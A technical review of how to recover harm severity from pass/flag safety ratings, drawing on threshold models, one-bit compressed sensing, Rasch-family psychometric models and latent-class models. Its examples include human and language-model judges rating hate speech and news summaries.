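Chen and colleagues show how knowing the test's design can remove this ambiguity. In a mathematics test, for example, the examiner may know that some questions require only algebra. An evaluator could similarly instruct some raters to judge only contempt. If they comply, their weight on danger is zero. The substitution would change that weight to −u, so the analyst can rule out the substitution.

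### Do different groups share an order?

Mishra and colleagues examine whether groups of raters order harms alike, using their looser version of the threshold model, in which each rater has a separate perception function. True severity can't be observed, so they compare each group's scores with a safe/unsafe reference derived from either trained raters or crowd raters outside that group.

They use two main metrics. For the first, monotonic precision area, they calculate the share of items at each score that are unsafe according to the reference. The metric is high if this share rises steadily with the score, and drops if a higher score has a lower share. The second, weighted recall area, is the probability that a rater or group scores a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

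When Mishra and colleagues simulated stricter raters, who moved some of their scores down the scale, the first metric changed little, while the second fell significantly. If raters can only pass or flag, the first metric becomes the share of unsafe items among those flagged minus the share among those passed. It then can't show whether a rater distinguishes severe outputs from very severe ones.

The comparison can be valid even though the reference raters' thresholds are also unknown. Mishra and colleagues prove that if higher scores go with higher severity at every possible threshold, the relation also holds for a reference that mixes thresholds, provided the thresholds are independent of the scores. Like the argument for random assignment, the proof relies on averaging.

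Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to the ratings of AI-generated images and to 107,620 online comments scored for toxicity by people from 0 to 4. On the images, which groups had the weakest results depended on the reference. Latinx and East Asian raters showed a weaker link between score and label when compared with trained raters, but Black groups scored lowest on both metrics when the reference was other crowd raters. They suggest that a crowd's collective judgment may miss severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, while the trained raters' guidelines may have covered those perspectives. On the comments, raters for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision area, and groups aged 18 to 24 did best on the two metrics combined.

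A low value therefore isn't enough to call a group of raters unreliable. Mishra and colleagues recommend qualitative follow-up and warn against using the metrics to exclude groups.

### From an order to an interval scale

An order becomes an interval scale if the probability of a flag depends only on θ − τ. Equal probabilities then mean equal distances, as with the three evenly spaced outputs in the earlier example. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out the general theory, additive conjoint measurement, in 1964. It applies to a table whose rows are, for instance, raters, whose columns are outputs, and whose cells are flag probabilities. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* describes the central problem as whether a monotonic rescaling can make every cell the sum of a row value and a column value.

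The table itself can show that the answer is no. Crossing response functions rule out the additive form, because a rater with a lower threshold would have to flag every output more often. A further test involves three outputs and three raters. Suppose rater 1 flags B at least as often as rater 2 flags C, and rater 2 flags A at least as often as rater 3 flags B. In the additive form, these observations mean that

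θ_B − τ_1 ≥ θ_C − τ_2 and θ_A − τ_2 ≥ θ_B − τ_3.

Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives θ_A − τ_1 ≥ θ_C − τ_3, so rater 1 must flag A at least as often as rater 3 flags C. If she doesn't, no severities and thresholds can fit the table. A single rater's response function can't provide such a test, because its shape depends on the chosen scale, as He shows.

Even when the additive form is correct, the labels determine distances only if the outputs and thresholds vary enough. In the next table, the outputs have severities 0, 1 and 2.6, and the raters have thresholds 0, 1 and 2. The analyst sees only the probabilities and doesn't know the curve that produced them.

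| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Middle rater | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Lenient rater | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The analyst can tell from the matching cells of 0.50 and 0.27 that the gap between outputs 1 and 2 equals the gap between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. We call this distance one step.

Without the lenient rater, the analyst would know only that output 3 is more than one step above output 2, because the middle rater flags output 3 more often than the strict rater flags output 2. The lenient rater supplies an upper limit. She flags output 3 with probability 0.65, which lies between the strict rater's probabilities for outputs 1 and 2, so output 3 is between one and two steps above output 2. More raters and outputs would narrow this range.

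Luce and Tukey's theory avoids such ranges by assuming enough variety to match any distance exactly. Real evaluations have finitely many outputs and raters. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite sets are enough to determine the scale up to its origin and unit.

The analyst also needs precise flag probabilities. Distinguishing 0.73 from 0.75 by two standard errors takes about 3,800 independent labels per cell. People may remember their earlier answers, so their repeated labels may not be independent. Language models can judge afresh each time but may rarely change their labels, as with Haiku. If most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the analyst learns little more than the Guttman order.

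Equal steps on the resulting scale still do not necessarily mean equal amounts of harm, because the additive form may hold only for a transformed quantity, such as the logarithm of harm. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give momentum as an example of a quantity that depends on two others, mass and velocity. Momentum is the product of the two, but its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

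## One-bit sensing: magnitude returns when thresholds are known

Signal-processing engineers also reconstruct hidden quantities from yes/no data but, unlike safety evaluators, they can often choose the thresholds. Boufounos and Baraniuk introduced this field, one-bit compressed sensing, in 2008. Its results show what an analyst gains from knowing a threshold.

The hidden quantity is a signal x, a list of n numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A sensor multiplies each number by a known weight and adds up the products, but reports only whether the sum is positive or negative. Engineers accept this loss because a circuit that detects only a sign is fast, simple to build and power-efficient. They take many measurements with different weights and try to reconstruct the signal from the signs. The word "compressed" refers to sparse signals, which are mostly zeros and need fewer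 measurements.

### Direction without length

For the signal (1.2, 1.6) and the weights 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, so the sensor reports a plus. For a signal five times as large, (6, 8), the sum is 12 − 8 = 4, again a plus. Multiplying a signal by 5 multiplies every sum by 5 and never changes a sign. The signs can therefore reveal the signal's direction, here the ratio of 1.2 to 1.6, but not its length, ‖x‖ = √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.

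Recovering the direction takes fairly few measurements. If s of the n numbers are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to s·log(n/s) (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2014, *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*). The analyst may not need to know how the sensors distort the sums. *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations* (Genzel and Stollenwerk, 2020) proves that a simple least-squares method recovers signals of length 1, up to a scale factor, under many kinds of unknown distortion.

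Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan (2026) write in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* that there is "no hope" of recovering the signal's length from plain signs. Researchers usually set the length to 1, just as they set σ = 1 in the probit model.

Rater labels have the same rescaling ambiguity, but they also leave the origin of the scale undetermined. In one-bit sensing, the analyst knows the origin because each sensor compares its sum with zero. A threshold of zero doesn't fix the unit, however, because multiplying every sum by the same positive number leaves its sign unchanged.

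A zero threshold can also make the signs useless. Fang, Shen and Li (2013), in *One-Bit Quantization Design and Adaptive Methods for Compressed Sensing*, give the example of sensors that locate a source from the intensity each receives. Intensities are never negative, so every sensor reports a plus wherever the source is. Similarly, the judgments of a rater who flags everything are uninformative.

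### Comparing with a known nonzero threshold

In *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, Knudson, Saab and Ward (2016) recover the signal's length by comparing each sum with a known nonzero threshold τ. A fivefold increase in the signal then changes some of the signs, because the threshold stays the same.

In one of their two methods, the engineer draws all the weights independently from a standard normal distribution. Each sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance x₁² + … + x_n², so its standard deviation is the signal's length. The probability that a sum falls below τ is

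Φ(τ/‖x‖).

The analyst computes the share of sums below τ and solves for ‖x‖. If the share is 0.6915 at τ = 1, then 1/‖x‖ = 0.5, because Φ(0.5) = 0.6915, and so ‖x‖ = 2. If he doesn't know τ, he can conclude from the same share only that ‖x‖ is twice τ. The table gives the share of sums below the threshold for several lengths.

| Length of the signal | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
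| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

A share of 0.69 can come from length 2 with threshold 1 or from length 4 with threshold 2. When the threshold is 0, the share is 0.50 at every length.

Knudson and colleagues also prove how many measurements are enough. The analyst must know beforehand that the length lies between two positive numbers r and R, and he sets τ = r. For an error of at most δ with probability at least 1 − ε, where δ is less than about 0.66R, it is enough to take

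m ≥ 4πe² · (R⁴/r²) · (1/δ²) · ln(2/ε)

measurements. The signal needn't be sparse, and the number n doesn't appear in the formula. The upper limit R matters so much because the share hardly changes once the signal is much longer than the threshold.

The guarantee is very conservative. If the length lies between 1 and 4 and the analyst wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula gives about 8.8 million measurements. By the usual large-sample approximation, about 165,000 would be enough even for a signal of length 4, the hardest case in that range.

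Their other method also recovers a direction. The engineer adds a known random shift, drawn from a standard normal distribution, to each sum before the sensor takes its sign. The signs are then the same as those of a longer signal, (x₁, …, x_n, 1), measured with the shift as the weight on the last entry. An ordinary one-bit method finds the direction of this longer signal. For (1.2, 1.6, 1), the direction is (0.537, 0.716, 0.447). The analyst knows the last entry should be 1, so he divides all three entries by 0.447 and recovers 1.2 and 1.6.

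For sparse signals, Knudson and colleagues guarantee that this method's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m^(1/5), where m is the number of measurements. At that rate, halving the error would take 32 times as many measurements. In their simulations, the errors of both methods shrank roughly in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the measurements roughly halved the error.

### Dithering

The random shifts in the second method are dither, which is noise that an engineer adds to a quantity before a yes/no comparison. Because the engineer generates the dither, he knows its distribution and can record each value.

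Let x now be a single number between −λ and λ, and let each shift be uniformly distributed between −λ and λ. The shifted number is positive when the shift exceeds −x, which has probability (λ + x)/(2λ). If a plus counts as 1 and a minus as −1, the expected average is

(λ + x)/(2λ) − (λ − x)/(2λ) = x/λ.

An average of 0.30 therefore means x is 3 if λ = 10 and 6 if λ = 20. Without dither, the sensor would output a plus every time in both cases.

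With λ = 10 and 1,000 measurements, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.3. If the sensor makes no errors, an analyst who also knows the value of every shift can estimate x much more precisely, because each sign shows which side of a known point x is on. These 1,000 points are about 0.02 apart on average, so the analyst can usually locate x to within a few hundredths. An analyst who knows only the distribution of the shifts gets a less precise estimate but still recovers both the origin and the unit.

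The dither must cover the range of possible values. If x is 15 and λ is 10, every sign is a plus, and the analyst learns only that x is at least 10. Similarly, if every rater flags an output, the analyst learns only that its severity is at least as high as the highest rater threshold.

### Random error as a source of distance

A sensor's own noise can serve as a dither. Baraniuk and colleagues point out that noisy one-bit sensing is equivalent to the logistic or probit model, with the cumulative distribution of the noise as the response function. An analyst who knows this distribution and the threshold can convert the share of positive signs into a distance.

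Suppose a judge has a known threshold of 5 and makes normally distributed errors with a known standard deviation of 1. If she flags an output in 84% of independent judgments, its severity is 6, because Φ(1) = 0.84. With a standard deviation of 2, the same share would put the severity at 7. A judge who makes no errors would flag the output every time, whether its severity was 5.1 or 50, so her labels would not show how far above the threshold it was.

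A very small error is almost as uninformative. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the judge would pass the output of severity 6 only about once in 32,000 judgments. Very large errors make the severity estimate less precise. With a standard deviation of 10, she would flag the output 54% of the time, and 1,000 judgments would give its severity with a standard error of about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 for a standard deviation of 1.

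Evaluators usually prefer consistent judges, and they are right to when deciding which side of a line an output falls on. To measure how far the output is from that line with consistent judges, they need thresholds in several places.

### Unknown thresholds from a known distribution

A pool of raters with different thresholds can provide the necessary variation even if no rater makes errors. The evaluator doesn't have to know any rater's threshold, as long as he knows how thresholds are distributed in the pool and draws raters from it at random.

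Let G(t) be the share of the pool with thresholds below t. An error-free rater flags an output of severity θ when her threshold is below θ, so the expected share who flag it is G(θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = G⁻¹(share who flag).

The severity θ is thus the quantile of the threshold distribution at the share of raters who flag the output. Suppose 70% of raters flag an output and the pool's thresholds are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The 70th percentile is 5 + 0.524 × 2, so θ is about 6.05. If the mean were 4, θ would be about 5.05. An evaluator who doesn't know the distribution learns only that the output lies at the 70th percentile of this pool's thresholds, and a stricter or more lenient pool would give it a different percentile.

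With 100 randomly drawn raters, sampling error in the share gives the estimate of θ a standard error of about 0.26. More raters would reduce that error, but not the error from assuming the wrong threshold distribution. For example, an evaluator who believes the mean threshold is 5 when it is 4 will overestimate every severity by 1.

The same approach works if raters also make errors. *Blind Sensor Calibration using Approximate Message Passing* (Schülke, Caltagirone and Zdeborová, 2014) handles an unknown sensor setting by averaging the response function over the setting's known distribution. If every rater in the example makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the errors and thresholds have a combined standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. A share of 70% then gives a severity of 6.17 instead of 6.05.

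### Estimating thresholds and signals together

When the same sensors measure several signals, the analyst can also learn about individual sensors. Schülke and colleagues distinguish supervised calibration, where an engineer tests the sensors on known signals, from blind calibration, where the engineer estimates the sensors' settings and the unknown signals from the same measurements. Blind calibration is sometimes the only choice, as when radio astronomers can observe only a partly known sky, or when someone has a blurred photograph but not the camera that took it.

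Blind calibration relies on each sensor keeping the same settings from one signal to the next. Schülke's doctoral thesis, *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016), tested it on simulated one-bit sensors with unknown thresholds. He drew each threshold from 20 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. The signals had 4,000 entries, about a quarter of them non-zero.

With only one signal, the algorithm could only average over the possible thresholds. As Schülke increased the number of signals to 5, 10 and 40, its accuracy approached that of an algorithm that knew every threshold. In another test, he drew the thresholds from a continuous uniform distribution, while the algorithm assumed they could take only 5 or 20 values. A finer grid and more signals again brought the results close to those with known thresholds.

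The algorithm was given the weights, the distribution of the signals and the range of the thresholds. Multiplying all signals and thresholds by 5 would leave noise-free signs unchanged, so the scale of the estimates came from the assumed distributions. Both tests used the correct threshold range, from −1 to 1, so they don't show what happens when the assumed distribution has the wrong centre or width.

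Schülke and colleagues mention that an algorithm can also learn some features of these distributions from the measurements. With raters, it could not learn the average threshold this way, because the labels don't fix the origin.

### Adaptive thresholds

An engineer who controls the thresholds can choose each one after seeing the earlier signs. To locate a number between 0 and 100, the engineer could start with a threshold of 50, then use 25 or 75 depending on the sign, and keep halving the remaining interval. Ten error-free signs narrow the interval to a width of about 0.1. Ten evenly spaced thresholds chosen in advance would leave a width of about 9.

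Baraniuk and colleagues apply this idea to whole signals. Their algorithm makes a rough estimate from a first batch of signs, then sets the next thresholds so that the new signs describe the difference between the signal and the estimate. The error falls exponentially with the number of measurements, whereas without adaptive thresholds it falls at best roughly in inverse proportion. The improvement stops once the error is about as large as the noise. Adaptive methods also need more elaborate equipment because, as Knudson and colleagues note, the sensors have to compute new thresholds during the measurements and transmit them for the reconstruction.

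Fang and colleagues prove that, with enough measurements and thresholds equally likely to fall above or below the sums, the reconstruction error is at most proportional to the overall distance between thresholds and sums. The best threshold is therefore right next to the sum it is compared with. Because the engineer doesn't know the sums, Fang and colleagues' method repeatedly moves the thresholds towards its latest estimate of them.

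A simpler approach is to use one constant threshold. In *Statistical mechanics analysis of thresholding 1-bit compressed sensing*, Xu and Kabashima (2016) calculate that a well-chosen constant threshold gives smaller errors than random thresholds, but the best value depends on the signal's unknown magnitude and sparsity. In the cases they examined, the best threshold made 75% to 85% of the signs positive, so they suggest adjusting the threshold until the share falls in that range. A share of 50% would mean a threshold of zero, which gives no information about magnitude.

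Evaluators can also move thresholds somewhat by changing what they ask raters. Baraniuk and colleagues mention survey questions worded so that people say yes only in an extreme case. To calculate severities from the answers, an evaluator would still need to know each question's threshold.

### How fast the error can shrink

Even with known thresholds, accuracy can improve slowly. Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan study signals that are only approximately sparse, with many small entries where an exactly sparse signal would have zeros. Let k measure how sparse the signals are, with a smaller k for sparser signals, and let the dither be uniform between −λ and λ. They prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, no method can guarantee an error much below the order of

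(λk/m)^(1/3).

Existing algorithms reach this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the worst-case error takes about eight times as many measurements, and doubling the range of the dither increases that error as much as halving the number of measurements. Without dither, the corresponding limit is (k/m)^(1/3), but it applies only to signals whose length is fixed at 1. Neither limit applies when the engineer adapts the thresholds during the measurements.

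The proof constructs two different signals that produce the same signs. With more measurements, any two such signals must be closer together, so the error can still shrink towards zero. Without dither, a signal of length 2 and one of length 10 in the same direction give identical signs for any number of measurements.

### Differences between raters and sensors

An engineer sets a threshold as a number in the units of the quantity he is measuring, whereas an evaluator can only give a rater instructions. Telling the rater to flag only outputs that could cause serious injury will probably make her more lenient, but the evaluator doesn't know whether her threshold has moved from 3 to 4 or from 3 to 8.

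The sensors' weights have no counterpart in safety ratings either. Knudson and colleagues can estimate a vector's length from the share of positive signs because the engineer chose the weights at random and so knows that the weighted sums are normally distributed around zero. To do the same for a set of outputs, an evaluator would have to assume a distribution for their severities.

Dither is also independent of the signal, whereas a rater's threshold may depend on the output she is judging. She may, for example, be strict about slurs and lenient about dangerous instructions. Drawing raters at random can't make an individual rater apply one threshold to every output.

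The approach based on a pool's threshold distribution is closest to ordinary rating practice, but the evaluator has to get that distribution from somewhere other than the labels. He could estimate it by having the raters judge outputs of known severity. If he reuses last year's estimate for this year's raters, he assumes that the two groups are equally strict, which he can't test from this year's labels alone.

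## Psychometric models that estimate rater strictness

Psychometricians use the ratings themselves to estimate how strict each rater is. Examination boards need such estimates because a strict examiner can give an essay a lower mark than another examiner would. These models can show how far apart two thresholds are, but not where either lies in absolute terms, because the labels fix neither the origin nor the unit of the scale.

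### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960, for people answering test questions. With outputs in place of people and raters in place of questions, it becomes

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ_i − τ_j,

where P is the probability that rater j flags output i. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a flag, or logit. This is the threshold model with a logistic F and every noise scale equal to 1.

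The analyst estimates one severity per output and one threshold per rater. Adding the same constant to every severity and threshold doesn't change the model's predictions, so the analyst sets the zero point by convention, usually by making the mean threshold zero. A severity of 1.2 then means 1.2 logits above the average threshold of these raters. The choice of zero point doesn't affect comparisons between raters. When *LLM Judges as Raters* moved the zero point from human scores to the judges' own average, the order of the judges stayed the same.

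The model also allows the analyst to compare two raters without knowing how severe any output is. Consider an output that exactly one of them flags. The odds that rater 1 flagged it, and not rater 2, are

e^(θ − τ_1)/e^(θ − τ_2) = e^(τ_2 − τ_1).

When exactly one of two raters flags an output, the output's severity cancels out of the odds that it was rater 1. If rater 1 is the one who flagged in 80% of these cases, the odds are 4 to 1, and her threshold is ln 4, or about 1.39 logits, below rater 2's. Each rater needs to label each output only once. Thomas Eckes, in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), calls this kind of invariance the most important advantage of Rasch models.

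Thresholds are usually easier to estimate than severities because each rater judges many outputs, while few raters judge each output. At best, the standard error is about 0.09 logits for a rater's threshold estimated from 500 labels and about 0.63 for an output's severity estimated from ten. If all ten raters flag the output, its estimated severity is infinite. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, notes that analysts then report a finite but outlying value.

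### Two raters and three outputs

Suppose repeated judgments have established these flag probabilities:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater, probability | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Lenient rater, probability | 0.059 | 0.200 | 0.692 |
| Strict rater, logit | −1.39 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Lenient rater, logit | −2.77 | −1.39 | 0.81 |

For every output, the strict rater's logit is about 1.39 higher than the lenient rater's, so their thresholds are 1.39 logits apart. For both raters, output 2 is about 1.39 logits above output 1, and output 3 is 2.20 logits above output 2.

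If the analyst sets the mean threshold to zero, the thresholds are −0.69 and 0.69, and the severities are −2.08, −0.69 and 1.50. Setting the strict rater's threshold to zero instead gives severities of −1.39, 0 and 2.20, with the same gaps between them.

The analyst can also check the model, because there are six probabilities and only four unknown differences. Suppose the lenient rater had flagged the outputs with probabilities 0.20, 0.33 and 0.60. Her logits would be −1.39, −0.69 and 0.41. The gaps between them, 0.69 and 1.10, would be half as large as the strict rater's, so the Rasch model couldn't fit both raters.

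### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model allows for raters who are not equally noisy:

log(P/(1 − P)) = a_j(θ_i − τ_j), where a_j = 1/σ_j.

Psychometricians call a_j the rater's discrimination. In the modified example, the lenient rater's discrimination is half the strict rater's, so her judgments are twice as noisy. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* gives each annotator who labels texts as racist or not a discrimination and a decision threshold. It also sorts the annotators into clusters and estimates a separate severity continuum for each cluster.

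The analyst estimates a severity for each output, and a threshold and a discrimination for each rater. The pass/fail judgments don't determine the origin or unit of the severity scale. Analysts commonly set the mean severity to 0 and the variance to 1, so a severity of 2 means two standard deviations above the average for that batch of outputs.

The Rasch model sets every rater's noise scale to 1, so one logit equals however many points of severity the raters' noise scale actually spans. The size of a logit can therefore differ between two groups of raters even if the model fits both perfectly. Suppose the noise scale is 2 points for crowd workers and 1 point for trained experts. Two outputs that are 4 points apart in severity are then 2 logits apart on the crowd's scale and 4 on the experts'. A company that replaced its crowd workers with experts would see the measured gap double, even though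 the outputs had not changed.

The same thing happens between individual raters in the two-parameter model, because each rater's discrimination multiplies the gap between two outputs. Eckes's chapter for the Council of Europe therefore doesn't count the model among those with the invariance property. However, the ratio of one gap to another is the same for every rater. In the modified example, the gap between outputs 2 and 3 is about 1.6 times the gap between outputs 1 and 2 for both raters.

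### The many-facet Rasch model

Raters often answer several questions about each output, and may choose from more than two answers. John Michael Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) adds terms for both:

log(P_k/P_(k−1)) = θ_i − δ_q − τ_j − κ_k.

Here P_k is the probability that rater j gives answer k to question q about output i, where higher answers mean more harm. The question's difficulty, δ_q, is how severe an output must be before raters tend to say yes, and κ_k is the extra step from answer k − 1 to answer k. With yes/no answers, rater j's threshold on question q is δ_q + τ_j. If a question about insults has difficulty −1 and a question about calls for killing has difficulty 3, a rater with τ_j = 0.5 has thresholds of −0.5 and 3.5, respectively.

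The analyst estimates all four sets of terms, but the data don't determine them uniquely. For example, adding 1 to every question's difficulty and subtracting 1 from every rater's term leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore usually sets the average question, rater and step terms to zero. The estimates are still in units of the raters' noise scale, which the model assumes is the same for all raters and questions.

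The model also assumes that a rater is equally strict on every question. In an evaluation programme for an AI agent, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that reviewers differed in strictness on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly differed on whether an event had occurred, such as the video freezing. One correction per reviewer would therefore be wrong for at least some questions. Changes between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewers' identities raised this to 16.2%.

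### Connectedness

None of these models can compare raters unless their judgments are connected. In an example adapted from *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, raters 1 and 2 judge outputs A and B, while raters 3 and 4 judge outputs C and D. Every output gets one flag and one pass. The four outputs look equally severe, but if raters 3 and 4 are more lenient, C and D are worse than A and B.

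Pass/fail labels can't determine the relative strictness of unconnected groups of raters, because each group can move along the scale independently. Any estimated difference in strictness between the groups is therefore arbitrary. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for the program Facets, standard errors and fit statistics are unaffected, so they can't be used to detect the problem, but the program checks for disconnected groups separately.

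One output judged by both groups can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the analyst has set each group's mean threshold to zero, and the shared output has a severity of 1.0 on the first group's scale and −0.5 on the second's. Since it is the same output, the analyst must add 1.5 logits to every value on the second scale. This raises the second group's mean threshold to 1.5, so its raters are more lenient on average than the first group's. The analyst can now also compare outputs that only the first group judged with outputs that only the second group judged.

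This comparison is imprecise. With ten labels from each group, the estimated shift has a standard error of at least 0.89 logits, and about 20 shared outputs would reduce this to 0.2. The analyst also has to assume that a logit is the same size in both groups. If the groups have different noise scales, the analyst needs at least two shared outputs of different severity to compare the gap between them on the two scales. A shared output that every rater in one group flags doesn't help much, because its estimated severity on that group's scale is infinite.

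A rater can also connect the groups if she judges some outputs from each and keeps the same threshold. Evaluators sometimes plan for this but fail to achieve it. Linacre describes schemes in which pairs of raters are supposed to change partners at each session but stay together. He advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while evaluators can still change the assignments.

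Even when every rater judges every item, the ratings may not determine all the distances between items. Linacre gives the example of 80 Olympic figure-skating performances scored by nine judges. The judges gave the top five performances only 58s and 59s out of 60, and gave no other performance more than 58. The scores showed that the top five were better than the rest, but not how much better in logits. Analysts had used this dataset many times, and Linacre missed the problem for ten years.

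If it is too late to collect more labels, the analyst has to add an assumption. He can assume that the two groups of raters are equally strict on average and attribute any difference in flags to the outputs, or assume that the two sets of outputs are equally severe on average and attribute the difference to the raters. Winsteps recommends trying both. For the two teams that each reported a 5% flag rate, either assumption would mislead the analyst into concluding that the raters were about equally strict and the models about equally harmful.

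### A hate-speech scale built from human ratings

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used a many-facet model to place 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on one scale. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered ten questions about each comment on topics such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

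Each rater saw only 26 comments. Twenty were new, and each of these went to four raters. The other six came from a reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal speech. The overlaps joined all the raters into a single network, and no rater saw only mild or only extreme comments.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comment scores, which they say is enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Their theory of hate speech had eight levels, from supportive speech to genocide. At that reliability, small differences between the continuous scores may be due to error.

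They also point out that this model requires each rater to be consistent but doesn't require raters to agree with each other. A strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers about many comments, so high agreement is not by itself a sign of good measurement.

### Language models on the hate-speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether language models could use the same questionnaire. They gave it to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated 5,990 comments from the corpus and 70 reference comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

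For the larger set, Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' answers alone. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. To compare the questions' difficulties, they shifted the human scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both scales. The questions about respect, attack and insult then had similar spacing, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. The models answered yes to these questions only when a comment was more extreme.

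This comparison assumes that a logit is the same size for humans and models, because a shift can't correct for a difference in noise. But a difference in noise alone would not explain the result. If the models were only less noisy than the humans, the whole scale would be stretched, including the lower end.

The same difference appears in individual comments. About 88% of both humans and models rated one comment about disabled people as a call for violence. But 75% of the humans rated it as a call for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models (11%). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most severe questions more literally.

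In a second analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human severities and question difficulties fixed and estimated the models' strictness on the 70 reference comments. Their "severity" parameter is higher for more lenient raters. All nine models scored below the median human, so they were more inclined to give hateful ratings. GPT-5.4 scored −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B scored −0.76. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 2.1 times those of a rater at zero.

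A single strictness estimate per model doesn't capture how strictness varies by question. All nine models were especially likely to say yes when asked whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less likely to say yes on dehumanisation, violence and genocide than their overall strictness would predict. Raising the models' thresholds to match the median human's would make them even less likely to say yes to the most severe questions.

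The models' strictness also depended on the prompt. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions so that genocide came first and sentiment last. This made most models more lenient, although the change was statistically significant for only four of the nine: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. The reported odds ratios range from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. With a ratio of 1.84, a model that had a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers would have a 35% chance after the reversal. Asking each question in a separate prompt changed most models little, but it made MiniMax M2.5 much stricter, moving it from −0.40 to −1.03.

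Human and model scales can differ much more on other tasks. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one many-facet model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 open-weight language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Differences in origin or unit can't explain this, because they don't affect correlations. With only the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

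### Correcting ratings of summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examines whether correcting for rater strictness changes which AI system looks best. It reanalyses ratings OpenAI collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. They used seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

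Most raters had strictness estimates near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly strict. One of the strict raters also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. A threshold alone can't describe that habit, so the model used a separate set of steps between scores for each rater.

A system trained on human-written summaries had a higher average score than one trained with human feedback. The order reversed when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a psychometric model without rater terms, and the ranking changed more drastically when they added those terms.

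It is unclear how much of this change is due to strictness. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a strict rater would have lowered every system's scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each system's summaries, because they could not estimate a joint model with a term for the system. Separate models can have different origins and units. If each sets the average rater's strictness to zero, for example, comparing the systems' results assumes that the average rater was equally strict with every system. The estimates for individual raters varied from system to system.

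### Latent-class models

A different family of models has no severity scale. Dawid and Skene (1979) assumed that each item has a true category and that raters sometimes report it wrongly. For safety labels, every output is either safe or unsafe. Let π be the share that is unsafe, f_j the chance that rater j flags a safe output, and m_j the chance that she misses an unsafe one. With three raters who err independently, the probability that all three flag an output is

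π(1 − m_1)(1 − m_2)(1 − m_3) + (1 − π)f_1·f_2·f_3.

The other combinations of labels have similar formulas. The analyst can estimate π and each rater's two error rates from the frequencies of all the combinations, without knowing which outputs are unsafe. The analyst then chooses by convention which class to call unsafe, usually assuming that raters flag unsafe outputs more often than safe ones.

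The model has no separate threshold, so a strict rater appears as someone who flags many safe outputs and misses few unsafe ones. But what counts as safe depends on the other raters. Suppose 60 outputs have severity below 3, 30 lie between 3 and 7, and 10 lie above 7. Three raters apply thresholds of 3, 3 and 7 without error. The 30 middle outputs get two flags each, and the 10 worst get three. The only two-class solution that fits these labels puts 40 outputs in the unsafe class and gives the lenient rater a miss rate of 75%.

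If the evaluator replaces one of the strict raters with someone whose threshold is 7, the middle outputs get only one flag each. The only solution now puts 10 outputs in the unsafe class, and the remaining strict rater wrongly flags a third of the safe ones. The estimated share of unsafe outputs drops from 40% to 10%, although the outputs are the same, because the majority's threshold now determines which outputs count as unsafe.

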